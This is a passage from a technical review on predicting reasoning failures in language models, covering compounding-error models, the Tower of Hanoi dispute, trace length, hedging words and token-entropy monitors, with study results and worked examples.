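Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a different explanation for a similar curve. They suggest that small inaccuracies in attention add up harmlessly until their total crosses a threshold, at which point the model writes a wrong token. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and a number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. When q is 2, it reduces to

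accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r·c²))

where c is the length of the task. If accuracy is 50% at length 100, this formula gives 94% at length 50 and 16% at length 200. A constant error rate would give 71% and 25%. The threshold model therefore predicts a long stretch of near-perfect work followed by a steep fall. *How Focused Are LLMs?* (2025) describes the same shape on repetitive tasks.

The researchers tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using eight tasks such as reversing a list or multiplying long numbers. The formula fitted most of the curves well, unlike one that assumed a constant error rate. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. The formula worked when a prompt forced the model to follow one method.

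A good fit with two adjustable parameters doesn't prove that accumulated noise is the cause. But given the shape of the curve, a forecaster who sees a model perform almost perfectly on short versions of a task and extrapolates at a constant rate will overestimate its performance on long ones.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about depth began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study of four puzzles. They chose puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules, and used a simulator to check every move. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

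"The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on large ones accuracy fell to zero for both. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models began to write shorter traces, although most had plenty of their token budget left. Putting a correct algorithm in the prompt hardly delayed the collapse. The paper concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving ability.

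A constant error rate per move can make accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi appear to collapse suddenly as disks are added. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success with eight disks, which take 255 moves. This implies an error rate of about 0.3% per move. At that rate, the model should succeed 92% of the time with five disks, 25% with nine, 6% with ten and 0.4% with eleven.

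Some results don't fit a steady error rate, however. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. It was nearly perfect on the 31-move version but failed an 11-move river-crossing puzzle after about four moves. The number of moves is therefore a poor predictor of failure across different puzzles, perhaps because the models had seen far more examples of the Tower of Hanoi than of river crossing.

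The most widely discussed reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days and argued that the study had mistaken output limits for reasoning failures. At about 10 tokens per move, a budget of 64,000 tokens can fit the moves for at most 12 disks. Some models also cut their answers short, writing that this was "to avoid making this too long". The river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people had no solution because the boat was too small, so the study had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles.

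Lawsen's point about the river crossing puzzle is correct and serious, but the token limit explains much less. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with nine disks takes 511 moves, or about 5,000 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models had already collapsed by that size. Deliberate stopping could explain some of the remaining failures, but probably not an incorrect move before move 50.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though the trials were too few for a firm estimate. Writing the program also tests a different ability, since a model can know a famous algorithm and still be unable to carry out 32,767 moves by hand.

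Later work mostly supports this distinction between knowing a method and executing it. Raju and Netrapalli relabelled the disks at random, so that a memorised solution would not help, and gave the models a simple rule for choosing each move. Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed on long sequences, along a curve that fitted the accumulated-noise formula. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine families of puzzles. It likewise describes Hanoi's difficulty in terms of small errors that compound as the solution doubles in length.

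The Apple study was right that accuracy collapses when models write out every step of a long solution, but this is weak evidence that they can't reason. Whether a model doesn't know the method or makes errors carrying it out matters less for forecasting whether an attempt will succeed, because the answer is wrong either way. It matters a great deal for the remedy, since a model that knows the method can write a program and have a computer run it.

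### Newer models on deep problems

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In their benchmark, a hidden rule turns a row of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. The rule has many terms. The model receives the first g terms and 32 example rows, and must find the next term. To do this, it has to work out and cancel the known terms' contribution to each row, so the amount of calculation grows with g.

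| Depth g | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

A random guess would be right one time in 220. The decline is certain, but the results don't show where it begins, because each model had only ten attempts at depth 15 and there were no tests between 15 and 127. Both companies have since released stronger models, which may well remain reliable at greater depths.

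The models always received the correct earlier terms, so a mistake at one depth could not carry over to the next. The models failed within a single long calculation. At depth 127, the 32 rows contain about 2,000 active terms, compared with about 240 at depth 15. When the models could use a program for this work, depth almost ceased to matter. A forecast based on depth therefore has to specify which tools the model has.

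### Whether models repair their errors

All the compounding arguments assume that an error, once made, stays. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but doubts that errors in real systems are independent and unrecoverable, especially when a checker guides the model. An earlier discussion under the post *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, on the forum LessWrong, raised a similar objection. A model that reasons in writing can notice and correct a wrong answer, so errors don't have to accumulate.

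The forecast changes a lot if the model can repair its errors. Suppose a model makes an error in 1% of its steps but later repairs 90% of those errors. Only one step in 1,000 then leaves a lasting error, so the 50% horizon is 693 steps instead of 69. The success rate still declines exponentially, but ten times more slowly. If the model could eventually repair every kind of error, the decline would level off. For example, if each step has a 1% chance of making a correct attempt incorrect, and each later step has a 10% chance of correcting it, the probability that the attempt is correct settles at about 91%.

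The success of long traces is strong evidence that most errors are not fatal. Under LeCun's formula, a trace of 128,000 tokens has at least a 50% chance of success only if fewer than one token in 180,000 does lasting damage. Models are unlikely to be that precise, since their traces often contain slips and corrections. Aravindan and Kejriwal's experiments provide further evidence, since the strongest models recovered from nearly all the wrong sums inserted into grade-school problems.

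There is also good evidence that models often fail to repair their errors. In self-conditioning, earlier errors make later ones more likely, and Sinha and colleagues found this effect both in their running sums and in more realistic agent tasks. On the largest puzzles, Shojaee and colleagues saw models settle on an early wrong solution and use the rest of their token budget on it.

The kind of task probably explains much of the disagreement. In an algebra problem, the model can usually catch a wrong value of x by substituting it back into the equation. In a running sum, a total of 412 looks as plausible as the correct 421, and nothing later in the task will contradict it. The model can find the error only by redoing the sum, with the same chance of making a mistake.

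In an experiment that fits this explanation, Koplow and colleagues let two small Qwen3 reasoning models solve one step by running code, then turned code execution off for the next step. The models could still see the working program and its output, and they had three chances to revise their answer. After revision, the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed at 0.4%, about the same as guessing, and the 4-billion-parameter model's fell from 0.2% to zero.

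## Forecasting from the wording and length of the trace

Task depth is the same for every attempt at a question, but the text differs between attempts. Anyone with the text can measure its length, count expressions of doubt and look for contradictions, without access to token probabilities or hidden states. These signals take little effort to collect. However, most published results come from finished traces, and some signals are available only once the trace is complete.

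### Why wrong traces are longer

Wrong traces tend to be longer than correct ones. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports this for Qwen3-8B on all three datasets it compares. *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern on the 4,428 mathematics problems of Omni-MATH. Each additional 1,000 words was associated with a 6.2% loss of accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 and 3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

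Trace length may correlate with errors because hard questions both need longer traces and cause more errors. A model may also write more after a mistake as it tries to recover, or the extra reasoning may itself introduce mistakes. If difficulty explains the whole correlation, length does not help predict whether a particular attempt will fail. If traces grow longer after a mistake, length does help, but only once the mistake has been made. Shorter traces would prevent failures only if the extra reasoning causes them.

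Differences in question difficulty alone can make wrong traces much longer on average than correct ones. Suppose a model always uses 1,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 90% of them right, and always uses 5,000 on hard questions and gets 20% right. With equal numbers of each, its wrong traces average about 4,600 tokens and its correct ones about 1,700, even though length can't distinguish a correct attempt from a wrong one at the same question.

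Comparing attempts at the same question removes this effect. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the shortest attempt at each mathematics question was on average 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points more accurate than a random one, depending on the model, and the longest was 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate. The comparison left out attempts that hit the token limit, so endless loops don't account for the gap.

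*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined where this effect occurs by comparing the length of each attempt with that of the correct attempts at the same question, using three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Length mattered mainly for questions that the model got right between 25% and 75% of the time. On those questions, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct attempts and fell for both shorter and longer attempts.

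Length made little difference on easier and harder questions. This is partly unavoidable because accuracy can't vary much on questions a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues' results on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard set of questions from many subjects, fit the same pattern. Both models scored about 9%, and length had no visible relation to accuracy.

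Some of the difference in length between attempts at the same question must come from text written after an error, since models often spend a long time trying to recover. Testing whether the extra reasoning also does harm requires an experiment that changes the length.

### Whether extra reasoning causes errors

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, argue that accuracy follows an inverted U as reasoning gets longer. With too few steps, each step is too hard. With too many, the model has more chances to make a mistake. In their model of the process, the chance of a correct answer is proportional to

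[(1 − σ)(1 − E)]ᴺ

where N is the number of steps, σ is the chance of setting up a step wrongly and E is the chance of then computing it wrongly. Splitting a task more finely lowers E, but σ stays the same and applies more often.

They tested this on small GPT-2 models trained to add up lists of numbers with a chosen number of additions per step. For problems with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 94% with 8, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. The problems were all the same length, so differences in difficulty can't explain the decline. The last drop is bigger than the formula gives. At a constant error rate per step, 89% at 12 steps would become 79% at 24, so the smallest steps were apparently less reliable. One possible reason is that the model copies out the remaining numbers at every step.

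The evidence from larger models is weaker. Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5 models write 60 solutions of varied length to each of 30 hard problems from the MATH dataset. The best length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model. The larger model's accuracy was up to 40 points higher at the best length than at the longest, but they used the same results to choose the best length and to measure this gap, which exaggerates it. These models also weren't reasoning models, and a 14-step solution is short by current standards.

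*Critical Thinking* (2025) finds that accuracy peaks at a certain length across ten logic and state-tracking tasks. According to *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026), AIME problems have no single best length, and the hardest have no clear optimum, although accuracy on them can still fall as reasoning gets longer. A forecaster therefore can't use a single length as a warning threshold.

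*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that longer reasoning can reduce the accuracy of reasoning models. In one task, the researchers tell the model that it has, for example, an apple and an orange, include as many as five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and ask how many fruits it has. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when prompts asked for longer reasoning. The researchers varied only the requested amount of reasoning, so the requests for more must have caused the extra errors. The traces often mentioned the simple answer before returning to the irrelevant numbers.

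Gema and colleagues also ran the models without a set reasoning budget, sampled five attempts per question and ranked them from shortest to longest. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% among the shortest attempts to 30% among the longest. Accuracy did not fall this way when prompts set the budget. Length is therefore a good warning sign for DeepSeek-R1 on this task, but this isn't good evidence that length causes the errors, because confused reasoning may just run longer.

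The harm also depends on the model and the task. On a version of the task with irrelevant Python code, OpenAI's o3 became more accurate with a larger reasoning budget. When Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits, more reasoning made it rely less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. A few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic benchmarks such as GSM8K. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to expose the problem, so we can't tell from them how common it is.

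*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop on HiToM, which tests whether models can track what one character believes about another's beliefs. Accuracy for o3 fell from 84% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69% at the highest. However, the researchers capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. DeepSeek-R1's errors on the test clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is about the length of 2,048 tokens, so the cap may have cut off some of these traces before the model could answer.

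### Longer traces and scattered errors

A model's wrong answers to a question can all be the same or can be spread over several different ones. Suppose the correct option is A and a model chooses it in four of ten attempts. The other six attempts might all choose C, or they might choose B, C and D twice each. Accuracy is 40% in both cases, but a vote among the attempts picks C in the first case and A in the second.

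Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these kinds of failure by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 when every failure is the same and 1 when the failures have no consistent direction.

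The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Errors were more incoherent on questions with longer reasoning, partly because those questions were harder. To control for difficulty, the attempts at each GPQA question were split at their median length. Errors were still much more incoherent in the longer half, but the two halves were about equally accurate. The same was true on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, when attempts were split by the number of actions.

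For forecasting, these two benchmarks are a serious exception to the results from mathematics. An attempt that ran longer than usual was barely more likely to be wrong, but its errors were more likely to differ from those of other attempts. This matters for the remedy because combining several attempts can cancel scattered errors but not a repeated one. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging the answers of E attempts reduced the variance to about 1/E of its original size and left the bias unchanged.

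Larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy on GPQA and made errors slightly less incoherent for every model except Sonnet 4. A trace that happens to run long is therefore different from one that is long because the model was given a larger budget, and a forecaster shouldn't apply a rule learned from one to the other.

### Using length before the trace ends

Before the final length is known, a live monitor can still use the fact that the model hasn't finished. Suppose a model gets 70% of a set of questions right, and that 90% of its correct attempts but only 40% of its wrong ones finish within 6,000 tokens. Of 100 attempts, 25 will still be running at that point, of which 7 will end up correct and 18 wrong. An attempt still running at 6,000 tokens therefore has a 28% chance of success, down from 70% at the start.

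This forecast is easy to compute and can be well calibrated on similar questions. But it is available only after the model has generated 6,000 tokens, and much of its accuracy may come from the difficulty of the question. A monitor that interrupts on this basis will also stop attempts that needed more time to reach a correct answer.

### Words that accompany wrong answers

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also checked which words appeared in wrong traces. For each word found in at least 300 traces per model and benchmark, they divided the accuracy of the traces containing it by the overall accuracy. A ratio of 0.5 means traces with the word were right half as often as average.

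| Word | DeepSeek-R1, Omni-MATH | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Omni-MATH | DeepSeek-R1, HLE | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| complexity | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| guess | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| stuck | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| hard | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.85 |

The HLE ratios are uncertain by 0.2 to 0.3 because so few answers were correct. On Omni-MATH, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was about 30% in traces containing "guess", compared with 72.5% overall.

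No confident word reliably predicted success. The words with the highest ratios were mathematical terms such as "equation" and "substitute", probably because both models did better than average on the mathematics questions in HLE. "So" had a slightly positive ratio everywhere, but this was likely chance. A likely reason for the lack of a signal is that a model that has missed its own mistake writes as confidently as one that has made none. The limited room for higher accuracy may partly explain the result on Omni-MATH, where overall accuracy was already about 70%, but it doesn't explain the result on HLE, where accuracy was only 9%.

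A rule that predicts failure when a trace contains any of the five words most strongly linked to failure had a Matthews correlation of 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on HLE, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If right and wrong answers were equally common, and the rule made both kinds of mistake equally often, these scores would correspond to an accuracy of about 65% and 61%. The scores are modest, but much better than those of the models' own confidence ratings. Adding trace length to a small neural network that used 25 such words made its predictions worse.

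The words partly indicate the problem's topic. The list of 25 includes "positions", "combination", "constraints" and "four", which suggest counting problems, and discrete mathematics was the weakest area of Omni-MATH for both models. A rule that looks for any occurrence of a word is also more likely to match long traces, which have more chances to contain it. The share of sentences with a hedge such as "might" or "perhaps" avoids that problem, but it correlated only weakly with accuracy on Omni-MATH (−0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude) and even more weakly on HLE. Hedging was also about twice as common on HLE as on Omni-MATH, so it rises with difficulty.

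*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) controls for trace length, model and individual question. On H-ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, hedges were still denser in wrong traces. On a second task, Cortes, the effect of hedging was unclear, but wrong traces repeated more five-word phrases. Hedging can therefore carry some information beyond question difficulty, though not clearly on every task.

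### Tracking confidence and doubt through a trace

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, follow how the balance of confident and doubtful wording changes through a trace. They tested four open models, GPT-oss-20B, QwQ-32B and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on little more than 100 competition problems. Their rule, called ConfDiff, works as follows:

1. Collect the expressions of confidence and doubt that a model uses, and keep those whose frequency best predicts whether its answers are right. Confident expressions include "exactly" and "no mistake". Doubtful ones include "wait", "might" and "I'm stuck". Each model has its own selection.
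2. Divide the trace into equal stages, for example 50, and calculate the density of each kind of expression in every stage.
3. Count the stages so far in which doubt is denser than confidence.
4. Predict failure if the share of such stages exceeds a threshold, which can differ from one point in the trace to another.

For instance, if doubt is denser in 7 of the first 10 stages, the share is 0.7, which would raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.6. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rule based on the curvature of the two densities, but it was less accurate and less stable.

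ConfDiff separated solved from unsolved questions early, after 2% of the trace for GPT-oss-20B. The trace is divided into 50 stages, so the forecast at that point depends on which kind of expression is denser in the first stage. The forecast's accuracy for GPT-oss-20B then slowly declined, perhaps because loops and accumulated errors make the later wording noisier.

This early result has a problem because the stages are percentages of the finished trace. The first 2% is 80 tokens in a trace that will end at 4,000 tokens, but 600 in one that will end at 30,000.

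The finished length of a trace can also leak into the forecast when longer traces get longer windows. Suppose every trace begins with doubtful expressions placed at random, averaging one per 300 tokens, and no confident ones. A 600-token window would contain at least one doubtful expression 86% of the time, but an 80-token window only 23% of the time. Because the rule treats an empty window as no sign of failure, it would flag many more of the long traces, which are more often wrong, even though doubtful expressions were equally frequent in short ones. Fixed windows, such as the first 500 tokens of every trace, would avoid this and could also be used while the model is still generating.

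In a second experiment, a monitor used ConfDiff to stop attempts that seemed likely to fail and prompted the model to briefly outline an approach instead. The table shows the tokens saved under two output limits, counting only questions the model got wrong.

| Model | Tokens saved, 2,048 limit | Tokens saved, 4,096 limit | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.1% | 62.7% | none |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 37.7% | 2.3 points |
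| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.9% | 80.4% | none |
| QwQ-32B | 43.2% | 55.4% | none |

The paper's headline saving of 62.7% to 93.6% is higher because it takes the better of two monitors for each model, and the other monitor classifies the question from hidden states before reasoning starts. Savings across all questions would be much smaller. QwQ-32B answered 71.5% of the questions correctly, so its 55.4% saving would fall to about 16% if every attempt were equally long. The saving also depends on the limit, since nearly all the wrong attempts would otherwise have reached it.

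For three of the four models, the monitor recognised every failure without losing any correct answers. It is hard to believe that wording alone predicts failure this well. Each model failed only a few dozen questions, and there were dozens of expressions and adjustable thresholds to choose from, so the rule may have been fitted to these questions. It needs to be tested on new questions, with the word lists and thresholds fixed in advance.

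### Contradictions as an early sign

Contradictions in a trace depend less on the model's style than words like "wait" do. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, on finding the best explanation for some evidence, such as a diagnosis that fits a patient's symptoms. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, split each trace into steps and scored properties such as uncertainty, backtracking and unresolved contradiction.

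Wrong traces had more unresolved contradictions from the first steps, before the model had settled on any explanation. For example, a trace might note that a patient has no fever and then list fever among the symptoms to explain. Counting hedges would miss this contradiction if the later steps showed no doubt. Wrong traces also showed more uncertainty and backtracking, but mainly around the middle.

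The finding is promising but hasn't yet been shown to work as a forecast. Salimi and colleagues compared right and wrong traces within each dataset, not within each question, so the wrong traces may contain more contradictions simply because their questions were harder. They checked samples of the judge's output by hand but didn't measure its accuracy systematically. They also didn't test how well early contradictions alone predict the outcome. A live monitor would also flag some contradictions that the model is about to resolve, because it can't distinguish them from those that will stay unresolved.

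### New models and new training

The wording signals transfer only partly between models. The same words accompanied errors in DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Claude wrote longer, more optimistic traces. But the strength of the link differed greatly. When its trace on Omni-MATH contained "guess", Claude was still right about 55% of the time, compared with 30% for DeepSeek-R1. A threshold set on DeepSeek-R1 would therefore produce many false alarms on Claude. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues' word network also kept some of its predictive skill when they trained it on one benchmark and tested it on the other, but they had chosen the words for their link to errors on both benchmarks, so this wasn't a clean test of transfer.

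Training can weaken the length signal without making a model less accurate. In *m2sv* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to match maps to street views, Gemini 3 Pro wrote more on questions that people found harder. Qwen3-VL-8B models trained for the task became more accurate but wrote traces of nearly constant length. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that training for brevity mostly shortened the wrong responses, which narrows the gap in length between right and wrong responses that a length-based forecast depends on.

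The relation can also reverse. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), longer reasoning made an untrained audio model much worse, but after training that rewarded good reasoning steps, accuracy rose with length up to a peak. The peak came at only 35 to 40 tokens, so this is weak evidence about long traces. When He et al. rewarded Qwen3-4B for short answers, its traces shrank at first and then grew again, mainly because the wrong ones got longer. Rewarding long answers lengthened the traces, but later in training the growth came with more repetition.

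Wording is probably even easier to change. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which suppressing words such as "wait" and "hmm" shortened the reasoning without lowering accuracy. A monitor that counts those words would find fewer signs of doubt in such a model, although the model would be wrong just as often. In von Recum and colleagues' experiments, adding "Wait" after a planted error helped models recover, so the words aren't harmful in themselves.

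Vanhoyweghen and colleagues suggest tracking hedges and harmful words across stages of training, but haven't done so. Contradictions may remain a useful warning sign for longer than hedges, because removing them would require the model to reason more consistently, or at least write as if it did.

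## Forecasting from token probabilities

Training can remove words such as "wait" from a trace, but the model still computes a probability for every token it might write next. These probabilities can reveal uncertainty that the text does not show. A model that gives the digit 7 a probability of 0.51 and the digit 5 a probability of 0.49 may still write "so x = 7" with no sign of doubt.

### From probabilities to entropy

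The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 0.97 has a log-probability of about −0.03, and one with probability 0.03 has about −3.5. Token entropy takes in all the candidates, including those the model didn't write:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.97 and 0.03, the entropy is 0.97 × 0.0305 + 0.03 × 3.507, or about 0.13 nats. An even split gives 0.69 nats, or one bit.

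Outsiders often can't compute average entropy exactly, and it is less reliable when the unlikely tokens are missing. *How Language Models Fail* had access to the 200 most likely tokens at each position from open models, but only 20 from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro and none from Claude.

### Uncertainty about wording

Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, which can be high even when the answer isn't in doubt. Before an equation, a model might assign equal probability to "so", "thus", "hence" and "then". The entropy is then 1.39 nats, about ten times the 0.13 above, although the same equation follows each word. But if the 0.97 and 0.03 are the probabilities of two digits, sampling the less likely one could make the answer wrong.

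Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate these kinds of uncertainty. If s is the probability that the next token is a connective or formatting, then

H = H(connective or content) + s · H(which connective) + (1 − s) · H(which content)

In one example, a model at a break between two thoughts may or may not write a connective, but the content that follows is nearly settled, with an entropy of 0.08 nats. In the middle of a calculation, the content has an entropy of 1.34 nats, but total entropy is still higher at the break. In small models trained on mathematics or distilled from a reasoning model, connectives and formatting made up 26% to 41% of the most uncertain fifth of positions.

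Ignoring connectives is an imperfect solution, because choosing "but" over "so" can change the argument's direction. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" for this reason. Most of them probably don't change the direction, though, since *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% served to plan the solution.

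A single spike in uncertainty is weak evidence of failure, even though *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* found spikes where errors begin. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, measured the model's confidence around words such as "wait" in traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Confidence dropped sharply at the word and recovered over about 50 tokens, and the drop had the same shape in right and wrong traces.

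Average certainty can also mislead. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found that in five open models, certainty was higher for digits, symbols and punctuation than for words, and higher for the later pieces of a word than for the first. A trace full of algebra can therefore have a higher average certainty than one written in prose, whether or not it is correct.

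Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a right answer. After a model wrongly writes that 17 × 6 is 112, it may assign very high probability to the tokens in every later line. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) notes that answer tokens can be very likely when conditioned on wrong reasoning.

### Turning the values into a forecast

The simplest summary is the average entropy of the trace. *REWIND* (2026) tested it on repeated answers to MATH500 questions. Entropy averaged 0.18 in correct answers and 0.37 in wrong ones, and the average predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.746. The AUROC was 0.724 for the largest jump in entropy between neighbouring tokens and 0.677 for the highest single value. These lower scores would be consistent with many spikes coming from wording.

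A live monitor can use a running average over the latest tokens, and the best window size depends on the monitor's purpose. *ARES* (2025) found individual decision points best with a window of a few tokens, because windows of 16 to 32 tokens already diluted the signal. Methods that score whole attempts use windows of a thousand tokens or more.

Another option is to keep only the worst window. Suppose nine windows of a trace have an average entropy of 0.2 and one has 1.0. The overall average is 0.28, the same as for a trace that stays at 0.28 throughout, but the worst window is 1.0 in the first trace and 0.28 in the second.

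The slope of the values may also help, because uncertainty usually falls as a correct solution takes shape. *InfoDensity* (2026) found this fall in correct traces from five models on four mathematics datasets. But in three of the models, entropy also fell in wrong traces, so a fall doesn't show that an attempt is going well. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) tracked uncertainty about the final answer after each step. The odds of a correct answer were 2.5 times as high when this uncertainty fell at every step, but the size of the total fall did not predict correctness. The method uses about 1,500 extra tokens per question.

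A monitor can also compare a trace with its own past, which allows for the fact that some traces are more uncertain throughout. One standard tool for detecting a lasting change is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. If zₜ is the confidence at token t, measured in standard deviations from a baseline, the running total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ − zₜ − κ)

and the monitor raises an alarm when S passes a chosen level. With κ = 0.5, a single token three standard deviations below the baseline adds 2.5, which disappears after five ordinary tokens. If confidence stays one standard deviation below, the total grows by 0.5 with every token. This should ignore brief dips at connectives. Mallappa tested CUSUM with a baseline from four other attempts at the same problem, and it did no better than a threshold on a moving average.

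### Profiles of whole traces

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* combines level and slope in what it calls an uncertainty trace profile. It uses three measures at each token:

- entropy
- p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token, which is highest when p is one half
- how strongly that probability would respond to small changes in the model's parameters, an estimate of how well the training data support the token

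The researchers computed each measure for both the next token and the model's eventual answer. They then summarised each series by its averages over the first quarter, middle half and last quarter of the trace, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A simple classifier used the resulting 30 numbers to predict whether the answer was right. The table gives the classifier's AUROC on GSM8K and on ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems.

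| Model | GSM8K | ProntoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.799 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.758 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.786 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.727 | 0.657 |

The 0.807 result is the best of ten, and the same model's profiles were almost useless on ProntoQA. Uncertainty was generally higher in wrong traces and usually fell less as they went on. The straight-line feature was less consistent, because correct traces followed a straighter line in Llama 3.1 but wrong ones did in the two reasoning models. A forecaster would have to learn this feature separately for each kind of model.

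One wrong trace shows how hard it is to find an error from a peak in uncertainty. Qwen3 was asked how much more likely one event was than another. It correctly calculated their probabilities as 50% and 25%, but then chose the ratio instead of the difference and answered 200%. Uncertainty at that choice was about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding 200 tokens, but many other peaks came earlier, and the largest ones were at the opening of the trace and at the "Final Answer" heading.

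### Committed failure and persistent uncertainty

*How Language Models Fail* proposes two kinds of failure. In committed failure, the model settles on a wrong path early, so the opening of the trace predicts failure best. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles on a path, and the forecast keeps improving until the end of the trace.

To tell them apart, the researchers took one trace per question and calculated the mean and maximum of five uncertainty measures over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and over the full trace. They trained a classifier on each window and scored it by PR-AUC, which reflects the share of alarms that are correct and the share of failures caught. Random guessing gives a score equal to the failure rate. If an early window beats the full trace, the best such window marks the commitment point, though only roughly, because they tested just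 six early windows.

With Gemma4-31B on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the score fell from 0.43 using the first 256 tokens to 0.37 using the full trace. With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500, it rose from about 0.76 using the first 128 tokens to 0.82 using the full trace.

More text can make a forecast worse because the classifier uses averages over the whole trace, which dilute early differences. Suppose entropy averages 0.6 over the first 256 tokens in failing traces and 0.4 in successful ones, and then averages 0.3 in both. By token 2,048, the overall averages are 0.3375 and 0.3125, so the gap has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.025. A forecaster that kept the early average as a separate feature would lose much less of this information.

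Of 23 combinations of model and dataset, 14 counted as committed and nine as persistent, and the predictions held in 20. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the 14 committed cases needed an early advantage to get that label. The weaker cases needed only an estimated 80% chance that the early window was better, and the researchers picked the best of six windows. If each window had an independent one-in-five chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 74% of the time. The windows overlap, so the true figure is lower, but the pooled advantage was only 0.013.

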